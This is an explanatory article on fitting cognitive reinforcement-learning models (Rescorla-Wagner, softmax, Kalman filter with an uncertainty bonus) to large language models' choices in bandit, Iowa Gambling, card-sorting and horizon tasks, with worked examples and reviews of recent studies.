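# Fitting cognitive reinforcement-learning models to language models' sequential choices

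## How a reinforcement-learning model is fitted to a language model's choices

Psychologists study how people and animals learn from reward by giving them the same simple choice many times and fitting a small mathematical model to what they do. The model keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, raising it after a good outcome and lowering it after a bad one. It has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fitting means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Those values are a short description of the learner. Since 2022, researchers have done the same with large language models, the text-generating networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

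The usual experiment is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The player chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards and can learn about them only by trying them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the usual learning rule in 1972 in a theory of conditioning, and it is now standard in psychology and neuroscience. In computational psychiatry, which looks for the computations behind mental illness, researchers compare fitted parameters between groups, such as people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. Wilson and Collins (2019) discuss this use in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a standard primer.

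Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, brought this approach to language models by treating GPT-3, an OpenAI network with 175 billion trained weights, as a participant in psychology experiments. In the journal version, Binz and Schulz (2023) argued that another high benchmark score meant little, because the newest models already beat people on most standard benchmarks, and that researchers could not tell from a score how a model had reached its answers. Psychologists face the same problem with people, and have built experiments in which different ways of solving a task produce different patterns of choices.

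Short written puzzles tested GPT-3 poorly. Its training data probably included the famous ones, and reordering the four cards in a well-known logic puzzle changed its answer. So Binz and Schulz also used tasks that a program generates afresh, including a bandit task and a two-step task on which GPT-3's choices looked like planning. They analysed the choices with regressions and simple counts. Two years later, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted full learning models to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model.

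### How a language model plays a bandit task

Given a text prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To have the model play a gambling game, experimenters write a small program that connects it to the game. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical setup. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y each round, wants as many gold coins as possible, and does not know how likely each planet is to have any. The history follows, with one line per round giving the planet visited and what was found there. The prompt ends with a question about the next round and a partial answer that stops after the word "Planet". The model completes the answer with one token, X or Y.

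The program reads the letter and gives a reward with the probability the experimenters set for that planet. It adds the choice and outcome to the history as a new line, then sends the entire prompt again. In Wang and colleagues' study, each run lasted 100 rounds, and they collected 200 runs per condition from each of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Researchers usually treat each run as one participant.

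The network's weights stay fixed during a run, and only the prompt changes, as the history of earlier rounds gets longer. Any improvement over the run is therefore in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by information in the prompt, and it disappears if the history is deleted.

A human player's brain changes with experience and she forgets things, whereas a language model is given the full record at every choice. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play economic games against computer opponents. They limited the models' record to the last 10 rounds, partly to imitate human working memory, but acknowledged that the comparison was still uneven because the people saw no record.

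Details of the prompt can affect a language model's choices, so experimenters randomise them where they can. Schubert and colleagues used a game with four casinos, each with two slot machines. They labelled the machines with random letters and shuffled the order in which the question named them. Experimenters also need a rule for replies outside the allowed letters, which Wang and colleagues scored as rounds without reward. The reinforcement-learning model is fitted only to the list of choices and rewards from each run.

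### The learning model and the likelihood of a run

The Rescorla-Wagner model keeps one number for each option, $V(a)$, its estimate of what option $a$ pays. When the player chooses $a$ in round $t$ and receives reward $r_t$, the estimate moves:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,[r_t - V_t(a)]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate. With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ it becomes the latest reward. Options the player didn't choose keep their old value.

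The softmax rule turns values into choice probabilities:

$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V_t(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V_t(k)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly choices depend on value. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the highest-valued option approaches 1. With two options, the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between their values and is $1/(1+e^{-\beta[V(A)-V(B)]})$.

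Comparing $\beta$ across papers can mislead, because $\beta$ multiplies a value and so depends on how the analyst codes the rewards. A player whose $\beta$ is 5 when a win counts as 1 has a $\beta$ of 10 when the same win counts as 0.5. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', write $\beta$ as $\tau$.

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a task model (the rules and reward probabilities of the game), an agent model (a hypothesis about how the player learns and decides) and a data model, which links the player's hidden decisions to the recorded actions and allows for slips. In the simple fits described here, a single parameter in the softmax rule covers both deliberate variety in choice and error.

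Given a run, the two equations yield a probability for each choice that the language model made. The product of those probabilities is the likelihood of the run under that $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Analysts add logarithms instead, since a product of a hundred fractions can become too small for a computer to store:

$$\log L(\alpha,\beta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the choice in round $t$. Each probability depends on the real history up to that point. The analyst feeds in the language model's own earlier choices and rewards, even where the equations favoured a different choice.

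In a three-round example, options A and B both start with a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3 and the inverse temperature is 5. The language model picks A and wins (reward 1), picks A again and loses (reward 0), then picks B. The first choice has probability 0.5 because the values are equal. The win produces a prediction error of 0.5, which raises $V(A)$ by 0.3 × 0.5 to 0.65. A is now 0.15 ahead, so the second choice has probability $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, or 0.679. The loss produces an error of −0.65, which lowers $V(A)$ to 0.455. B's value is still 0.5, so the choice of B has probability 0.556. The product of the three probabilities is 0.189, and the sum of their natural logarithms is about −1.67.

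Other settings score the same three choices differently:

| Learning rate | Inverse temperature | Choice 1 (A) | Choice 2 (A) | Choice 3 (B) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.556 | −1.67 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.506 | −1.95 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.883 | −0.92 |
| any | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −2.08 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero is better, so the fast learner fits the choices better. This makes sense because a player who relies mostly on the latest outcome would stay after a win and leave after a loss.

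### Finding the parameters

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the highest log-likelihood. One way to find them is to try a grid of values. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which compares people and language-model agents deciding in pairs, does this in three stages for each agent separately. Grids take much more computation as parameters are added, and many analysts instead use algorithms that climb the likelihood surface step by step. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that the fitting problem is not convex for a wide range of these models, so such an algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the highest peak and can stop at a lower one. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result.

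The three-round example also shows how maximum likelihood can go wrong. For any learning rate above zero, as $\beta$ increases without limit, the equations predict the second and third choices with near certainty. The log-likelihood rises towards −0.69, and the best $\beta$ is infinite. Maximum a posteriori estimation guards against this by maximising the log-likelihood plus the log of a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that the analyst chooses before looking at the data. Schubert and colleagues used a beta distribution with both parameters at 1.1 for learning rates, which is almost flat between 0 and 1, and a gamma distribution with parameters 1.2 and 5 for the inverse temperature, which declines at high values. An extreme estimate then requires a good deal of data. In a short run, however, the estimate partly reflects the prior, and Wilson and Collins warn that bad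 priors cause problems of their own.

Hierarchical fitting estimates the parameters of all the runs at once. It assumes that they come from a group distribution, and it estimates that distribution's centre and spread along with the individual values. When a run contains little information, the group distribution pulls its estimate towards the centre. Wang and colleagues fitted their 200 runs per condition this way. The assumption is natural for human volunteers, since people differ, but it is less clear what population a language model's runs represent. Two runs of one model share every weight and differ only in the rewards drawn, sometimes the labels, and any randomness in sampling. Binz and Schulz asked whether a model trained on text by a great many people should count as one participant or many, but had no answer. In one of the games that Sohail and colleagues ran, switching rates varied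 more between people than between runs of any one language model. Extra runs narrow the interval around a group average, but because they use the same network and the same prompt, they cannot show how a different wording would have changed the results.

### Choosing between models

Analysts rarely fit only one model. Schubert and colleagues, for instance, compared the standard Rescorla-Wagner model with a version that has two learning rates, one for better-than-expected and one for worse-than-expected outcomes. The larger model contains the smaller as a special case, so at its best settings it can never have the lower likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for the additional freedom:

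$$\text{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood at the fitted values. Lower is better. A run in the four-casino game has 96 choices, so one more parameter adds $\ln 96$, about 4.56, and has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.28 to pay for itself.

If every candidate was equally plausible beforehand, BIC scores convert into approximate posterior model probabilities:

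$$p(m \mid \text{choices}) \approx \frac{e^{-\text{BIC}_m/2}}{\sum_i e^{-\text{BIC}_i/2}}$$

If two models differ in BIC by 1, the one with the lower BIC has a probability of only 0.62, while a difference of 5 raises that to 0.92. Schubert and colleagues computed such probabilities for each run and then averaged them.

An average can hide differences between runs, so it helps to see how many runs each model fits best. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, a model in which players take account of their partner had the lowest BIC for 68% of the people and 53% of the language-model agents, so other candidates fitted nearly half the agents better. The ranking also covers only the models included in the comparison, and the best of them may still describe the choices poorly, a problem Wilson and Collins call the elephant in the room.

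### Inverse temperature and decoding temperature

Language models have a temperature of their own, and the shared name causes confusion. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The decoding temperature $T$ divides those scores before sampling:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The experimenter sets the temperature $T$ when sending the prompt, if the provider allows it. At $T = 0$, the model always returns the token with the highest score. Sohail and colleagues ran most of their models at $T = 0$, but they ran GPT-5 at $T = 1$ because OpenAI restricted the setting.

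This is the softmax formula again, with $1/T$ in place of $\beta$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is an estimate that multiplies values the analyst's equations computed from past rewards, whereas the decoding temperature $T$ is a setting that divides scores the network computed from the whole prompt. Those scores may also depend on an option's letter or its place in the question. The two parameters would be related by $\beta = c/T$ only if the network's scores were proportional to the Rescorla-Wagner values, $z = cV$.

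Binz and Schulz set the language model's temperature to $T = 0$ for their bandit task, and Schubert and colleagues did so throughout. The reply to a given prompt is then deterministic, so there is no choice noise in the ordinary sense. The fitted inverse temperature $\beta$ can still be modest, because the equations mispredict some choices and the fit lowers $\beta$ to account for them. A low $\beta$ at $T = 0$ therefore means that the language model's choices depended on something the equations leave out, whereas in a person it may well reflect noisy choosing.

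Wang and colleagues tested decoding temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 in four combinations with top-p, a setting that discards unlikely tokens before sampling. They capped the fitted inverse temperature at 5. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model, reward scheme and decoding setting, the group estimate was above 4.98. The exception was Gemini-2.5 at $T = 2$ with one good planet and one poor one, where the estimate was about 0.93. Large changes in decoding temperature therefore mostly left the fitted inverse temperature unchanged, but the cap weakens this evidence because estimates so close to it had little room to reflect changes in the choices. Choices did become more variable at $T = 2$. With two equally poor planets, DeepSeek switched after about 3% of its losses at $T = 0$ and roughly 15% at $T = 2$.

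### Describing, predicting and explaining

Suppose a fit gives a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5. Researchers can use that result in three ways, each of which requires its own evidence.

Two fitted parameters are a useful summary of a hundred choices if the reinforcement-learning model captures the main patterns in the run and the choices contain enough information to estimate the parameters, which they sometimes do not. The fit implies nothing about the network's internals, but comparing two language models on the same task does not require knowing about them.

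A fitted model can predict each next choice well from the real history yet fail to reproduce the behaviour when it simulates a whole run by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this with a reversal task, in which one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20% for the first 50 rounds, after which the first is no longer the better option. A "repetition model" that favours one option with a fixed probability, whatever happens, predicts recorded choices reasonably well. In simulation, however, it cannot learn to abandon an option that has stopped being rewarded, which is the behaviour the task is designed to measure. Because of this problem, Wilson and Collins insist on simulating new runs from the fitted parameters and checking them against the real ones. When Sohail and colleagues did this, the winning model reproduced the behaviour of some language-model groups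 better than others, so they limited their conclusions about hidden reasoning.

The fitted model explains the network's choices only if the network computes something like values and prediction errors as it processes the history. Choices alone are weak evidence for this. The Rescorla-Wagner model needs a running estimate because it doesn't store earlier rounds, but the network's input includes all of them, so it could just as well be counting wins. Schubert and colleagues, whose argument rests on fitted learning rates, acknowledge that some other process could be producing the pattern they found.

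## Learning rate: how much weight recent outcomes get

Besides setting how far each prediction error moves an option's value, the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how quickly old outcomes lose their influence. This is easier to see if we rearrange the Rescorla-Wagner update for the chosen option:

$$V_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, r$$

The new reward enters with weight $\alpha$, and everything already in the estimate shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$. The reward from one choice earlier has shrunk once, the reward before that twice, and so on. After $n$ choices of the option, its value is

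$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n V_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\alpha(1-\alpha)^k\, r_{n-k}$$

where $V_0$ is the starting value and $k=0$ is the latest outcome. An outcome from $k$ choices ago therefore has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. Only choices of that option count, however many rounds pass between them.

| Outcome | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
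| 1 choice earlier | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| 2 choices earlier | 0.081 | 0.147 | 0.009 |
| 5 choices earlier | 0.059 | 0.050 | below 0.001 |
| 10 choices earlier | 0.035 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Latest five together | 0.410 | 0.832 | above 0.999 |

At a learning rate of 0.9, the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest outcome. At 0.1, the starting value still has 35% of the weight after ten outcomes, so the starting value the analyst chooses can affect the fit. Wang and colleagues started the values of both planets at zero, while Ostwald and colleagues started their learner's estimate at 0.5.

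### Constant and falling rates

A player could instead give every outcome the same weight and keep a plain average. The average after $n$ outcomes follows from the previous one:

$$\bar r_n = \bar r_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(r_n - \bar r_{n-1})$$

This is the Rescorla-Wagner update with $1/n$ in place of $\alpha$, so the tenth outcome moves the estimate by $1/10$ of the prediction error and the hundredth by $1/100$.

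Ostwald and colleagues proved a closely related result for a task with two buttons whose reward probabilities add up to 1. An ideal Bayesian learner that starts by treating every probability as equally likely makes the same estimates as a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose learning rate for the $n$th outcome is $1/(n+2)$. They fitted this falling-rate model and a constant-rate model to 60 people, each of whom played ten games of 30 rounds. By BIC, the falling-rate model fit 44 people better, and the constant-rate model fit the other 16 better. Part of that margin comes from BIC's complexity penalty, because the falling-rate model has one fewer free parameter.

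If a player's learning rate falls over time but the analyst fits a constant rate, the estimate lies between the higher early rates and the lower later ones. The same player will therefore tend to get a higher estimate from a run of 20 rounds than from a run of 200, which makes learning rates from experiments of different lengths hard to compare.

### Volatility

*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* distinguishes volatility, which is how often the underlying rewards change, from stochasticity, which is the ordinary scatter of outcomes around a fixed value. The learning rate should be high when rewards are volatile, because old outcomes no longer apply, and low when they are stochastic, because any one outcome carries little information.

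To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an option gives a reward of 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, and after 50 choices that probability drops to 20%. The table gives the estimate's typical error (its standard deviation) just before the drop, and the number of further outcomes it takes for the average estimate to fall to 0.5.

| Learner | Typical error before the drop | Outcomes needed afterwards |
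|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.06 | 50 |
| Constant rate 0.1 | 0.09 | 7 |
| Constant rate 0.3 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Constant rate 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 |

The equal average is the most accurate learner until the drop, but by far the slowest to adjust after it. So we can't judge whether a fitted rate of 0.1 or 0.7 is good or bad without knowing how often rewards changed and how noisy they were. For example, the low rates that Wang and colleagues fitted in two-armed bandits came from planets whose odds never changed. In Ostwald and colleagues' simulations of another stable task, raising a constant rate above 0.1 made choices worse. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) let learning rates evolve over simulated generations, and the average rate rose with volatility.

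A player can do better than any constant learning rate by adjusting the rate over time. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's 1980 theory of conditioning, surprising outcomes speed up later learning and well-predicted ones slow it down. People often adjust their rate. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, people's average fitted rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. In *Affective bias as a rational response*, learning rates for wins rose when wins were volatile, and the same held for losses. The inverse temperature did not change, which is some evidence that it and the learning rate measure different things in people.

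People don't always learn faster when the environment is volatile. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* used a foraging game designed so that an ideal learner would learn faster under volatility. Adolescents and adults instead had lower learning rates in the volatile version than in the stable one, and adapted by choosing more randomly.

Centaur is a language model that its developers trained further on records of people's choices, including choices in a task with several reversals. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested it in 32 simulated runs of a bandit task with one reversal. Its shift away from the option that had stopped giving rewards was weak and varied a lot between runs, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

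### When the whole history is in the prompt

A language model can reread the complete record at every choice, so it could weight a win in round 3 as heavily as one in round 90. A constant learning rate fitted to its choices summarises how an outcome's influence on them varies with its position in the record, whether or not the network keeps a running estimate of each option's value.

Prediction tasks show this weighting more directly, because researchers can read the probability a model gives to the next coin toss instead of inferring it from choices. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error came from poor starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026) followed models through 100 flips, one per turn. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions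 often moved further towards 0 or 1 than the evidence justified. An extreme prediction could come from a high learning rate, or from a model that weighs all the flips equally and then answers with the likelier side. Testing how the prediction changes after a few contrary flips would help distinguish the two.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave small open language models 100 die rolls in which the favoured face changed at roll 51, and sequences of numbers whose mean shifted. To estimate forgetting directly, they fitted a Bayesian learner that discounts its earlier evidence by a factor $\gamma$ before each new observation. With $\gamma = 1$, the learner forgets nothing. With $\gamma$ below 1, in a long sequence, it acts much like a learner with a constant learning rate of $1-\gamma$, apart from the influence of its starting beliefs. The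 fitted $\gamma$ was below 1 for every language model. I don't think this proves steady forgetting, because every sequence contained a change, and a model that detected the change and then ignored the first half could also produce a $\gamma$ below 1.

The effective learning rate also depends on how past outcomes are presented. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open-weight models 64 coin tosses, either listed in full or summarized in one line as counts of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and worked out how many observations the earlier belief was worth. For an ideal observer, it is worth 64 in both cases. Across the models, it was worth 20 to 53 tosses with the full list and 9 to 151 with the summary. A belief worth $w$ observations moves by roughly $1/(w+1)$ of the next prediction error, so the same evidence produced effective learning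 rates from below 0.01 to about 0.1. When the models first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the earlier belief was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either format.

A stored value with a fixed learning rate would not behave this way, because its response to the next outcome does not depend on how earlier outcomes are presented. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence from the text each time. The models were predicting coin flips, not choosing for reward, but the results suggest that replacing a round-by-round history with a summary table could change a bandit player's fitted learning rate even when the network is unchanged.

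### Memory in the Iowa Gambling Task

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted learning models to choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, which is richer than the two-armed bandit. The player draws from one of four decks in each of 80 rounds. Decks A and B pay more per draw than C and D, but their occasional penalties are so large that they are poor choices in the long run, while C and D yield a net gain. Penalties are rarer in B and D than in A and C.

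The study compared 120 people with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, models from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt described the decks as treasure chests, listed all earlier choices and outcomes, and included an instruction to give a brief reason before each choice. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, but they differed in which good deck they chose most. In the last ten rounds, Claude chose D 88% of the time and o4-mini chose C 80% of the time, while people split their good choices almost evenly between the two.

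The fitted model first converts each payoff $x$ into a subjective value $u$, equal to $x^{\alpha}$ for gains and $-\lambda|x|^{\alpha}$ for losses. Here $\alpha$ is outcome sensitivity, not a learning rate, and $\lambda$ gives losses extra weight. The value $E_j$ of deck $j$ then changes every round:

$$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

where $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 if the player chose deck $j$ and 0 otherwise. Li, Zhang and colleagues call $A$ the learning rate, but it is the share of the old value that survives each round. A high $A$ means a long memory. For a deck chosen every round, it corresponds to a Rescorla-Wagner learning rate of $1-A$, so their "higher learning rate" is a lower one in the usual sense.

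| Player | Retention $A$ | Weight of an outcome ten rounds older than the latest, relative to the latest | Outcome sensitivity | Choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

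The first, third and fourth columns are the study's means, and the second is calculated from the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues' equation and estimates imply that the models weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than people did, although the paper states the opposite. The difference in memory is unsurprising, since the models had every past outcome in the prompt, while people saw each round's result and a running total.

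Choice consistency acts as the inverse temperature, but comparing it across rows is risky because it multiplies $E_j$, which is a sum of past outcomes rather than an average. If a deck yields the same subjective value every round, its $E_j$ builds up to about 3.4 times that value at people's retention and about 45 times at DeepSeek's. Two players with equal consistency can therefore differ greatly in how predictable their choices are.

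Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, ran the same task with 1,763 Chinese students and three models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. They simulated 48 participants per model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded the baseline GLM runs, which repeated choices without adapting. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview earned more than the students as a whole and about as much as the best 48 students.

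The model they fitted comes from Ligneul (2019), *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*. It has a decay parameter that works like $A$, where 1 means that all past outcomes count in full. It also gives each deck an exploration weight, which drops to zero when the player picks the deck and then returns towards a fixed bonus. The parameter called the learning rate sets the speed of that return, so the differences in it that Zhang, Hou and colleagues found between people and language models concern exploration, not reward.

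In both studies, the language models were more sensitive to payoff size than people in general and, with the caveat about scale, chose more consistently. The results on memory differ. In the Chinese study, people retained past outcomes longer than the language models did, and this was also true of the best 48 students. Differences in the language models and payoff schedules may fully explain the conflicting results, but the fitted equations may also contribute. Ligneul found that people try all four decks in a row more often than chance, especially early on. Fitting a cognitive model without an exploration term to such choices can make people appear to forget quickly. Fitting both cognitive models to both sets of choices would test this.

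In both studies, language models scored high without having human-like parameters. The clearest evidence is that the language models matched the best 48 students in earnings and in sensitivity to payoffs, but not in memory or consistency.

### Rule changes in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the five models, and another 120 people, on a task where the right answer changes. In each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was correct. The matching rule changes after eight correct matches in a row. Players know that it can change but not when.

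The fitted model spreads attention over the three possible rules. After a correct match, the attention vector $\mathbf{a}$ moves towards the rules that fit the feedback:

$$\mathbf{a}(t+1) = (1-r)\,\mathbf{a}(t) + r\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

The signal $\mathbf{s}$ divides all the attention among the rules under which the chosen card matched. After an error, it divides attention among the rules under which the card did not match, and a second parameter $p$ replaces $r$. The study calls $r$ and $p$ reward and punishment sensitivity, but they are ordinary learning rates, one for each kind of feedback. A third parameter measures choice consistency.

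Four of the models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The same four had higher reward sensitivity and consistency than people, and all five had higher punishment sensitivity. The difference in reward sensitivity is tiny, with people averaging 0.9974 and GPT-4o 0.9997, but the standardised effect size is about 19 because the estimates within each group hardly vary. Hierarchical fitting pulls individual estimates together, which can produce a very large standardised effect size from a negligible difference. Punishment sensitivity differed more, at 0.92 for people and between 0.95 and almost 1 for the models.

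The four high-scoring models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse. A perseverative error is continuing to use the old rule after it has changed. The models aren't necessarily rigid, since even a perfect player can't know that the rule has changed until a match fails.

Learning rates this close to 1 would lead to poor choices in the Iowa task, where a single penalty is weak evidence about a deck. In card sorting the feedback is never random, so one error is enough to rule out the current rule. The same five models had implied learning rates of 0.01 to 0.14 in the Iowa task and above 0.94 in card sorting. The estimates for people also rose, from 0.29 to above 0.92.

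## Exploration: noise in choice and the search for information

The learning rate describes how a player's estimates change, and the inverse temperature describes how closely choices follow them. Researchers often read a low inverse temperature as exploration, meaning that the player tries options other than the one that looks best. But a single inverse temperature combines several causes of such choices. Players may choose noisily, or they may pick an option because they know little about it. With a language model, sampling the reply can add further randomness.

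### A choice rule with an uncertainty bonus

To separate noise from the search for information, analysts add a term to the softmax rule:

$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\beta[V_t(a)+\varphi S_t(a)]}}{\sum_k e^{\beta[V_t(k)+\varphi S_t(k)]}}$$

Here $S_t(a)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the value of option $a$, expressed as a standard deviation. The uncertainty bonus $\varphi$ is the number of reward points that one unit of uncertainty is worth to the player. A positive $\varphi$ means directed exploration, a negative $\varphi$ means avoiding uncertain options, and a low $\beta$ means random exploration.

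The Rescorla-Wagner model does not track uncertainty, so analysts usually replace it with a Kalman filter, which tracks both the estimated mean reward of each option and the uncertainty of that estimate, $S$. Its learning rate is $S^2/(S^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rewards around their mean, and each outcome shrinks $S^2$ by the same fraction. If $S$ starts at 10 and $\sigma^2$ is 10, the first three outcomes get learning rates of 0.91, 0.48 and 0.32, and $S$ falls to 3.0 after one outcome and 1.8 after three.

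Suppose two players have just chosen option A, which they estimate to be worth 4 points more than B. One chooses noisily, with an inverse temperature of 0.2 and no bonus. The other looks for information, with an inverse temperature of 0.5 and a bonus of 2.

| Earlier tries | Noisy player picks B | Information-seeking player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A three times, B once | 31% | 31% |
| A and B three times each | 31% | 12% |
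| A once, B three times | 31% | 4% |

In the top row, B's extra uncertainty of 1.2 adds a bonus of 2.4 points, which cuts A's lead to 1.6. Since 0.5 × 1.6 equals 0.2 × 4, the two players switch equally often. An analyst who fitted the plain softmax rule only to moments like this would give both players an inverse temperature of 0.2. The difference between the players appears only when the uncertainty changes while the values stay the same.

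Sampling noise is easier to isolate in language models than in people. An experimenter can send a model the same prompt many times, and the replies differ almost entirely because of decoding. People remember earlier trials, so an experimenter can't run this check cleanly on them.

### The horizon task

In an ordinary bandit run, players mostly choose the option that looks best, so it becomes the one they know most about. Value and uncertainty are then correlated, which makes $\beta$ and $\varphi$ hard to separate when fitting the model. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task in 2014 to separate value from uncertainty.

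Each game has two slot machines with fixed average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, so the player sees either each machine twice, or one machine once and the other three times. The player then gets one free choice or six. What the player learns from the first free choice can improve later choices only in the games with six, where five choices remain.

Analysts compare the first free choice in the short and long games. When the player has seen more outcomes from one machine, a stronger preference for the less familiar machine in long games indicates directed exploration. When the player has seen equally many from each, neither choice would provide more information, so choosing the lower-paying machine more often in long games indicates random exploration.

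Binz and Schulz scored single choices with the same logic, as did *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tasks for language models. The less familiar machine will have the higher average in about half the games, so a player who ignores information will still choose it often. A raw count of these choices therefore means little without a comparison between short and long games, which removes this baseline. GPT-3 did as well as people in the short games, where exploring is useless, but showed little directed exploration.

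Luo, Xiong and colleagues pooled horizon-task data from 1,392 people in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026). Both the information bonus and the fitted noise were higher in long games than in short ones. To test whether the noise was actually a strategy too subtle for the simple model to capture, they trained neural networks to predict the same choices. The networks predicted 81% of choices correctly in short games and 73% in long ones, almost exactly matching the simple model. Adding the player's identity as an input raised accuracy to 82% and 76%, but most of the gap between short and long games remained. Choices also became more predictable as a long game neared its end. People therefore seem to make noisier choices when exploration is worth more, although the networks could have missed a pattern.

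### People, language models and algorithms on the same tasks

In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), since published in an INFORMS journal, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted the uncertainty bonus to language models' choices on two tasks that psychologists had already run with people.

In the stationary task, each game has two machines and lasts ten rounds. Each machine's mean reward is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and stays fixed throughout the game. The human data come from 45 people who played 20 games each, and each language-model configuration played 300 games. In the drifting task, four machines start with mean rewards of 20, 40, 60 and 80, which drift over 300 rounds but tend to return towards 50. The data for this task come from 31 people and 15 runs of each configuration.

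Zhang and colleagues tested three models that answer directly, with and without a prompt to "think out loud", and three that can produce a reasoning trace before answering. They fixed the Kalman filter's noise and drift at each task's true values and estimated only the choice parameters: the inverse temperature, the uncertainty bonus and a bonus for repeating the last choice. Regret is the points lost compared with always choosing the best machine.

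| Player | Stationary: $\beta$ | Stationary: $\varphi$ | Stationary: regret | Drifting: $\beta$ | Drifting: $\varphi$ | Drifting: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 13.5 | 0.09 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 12.7 | 0.04 | −10.46 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 11.0 | 0.08 | −6.06 | 3,686 |
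| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 15.7 | 0.10 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 10.9 | 0.14 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 16.6 | 0.09 | −3.46 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.20 | 11.9 | 0.07 | −6.56 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.56 | 14.1 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
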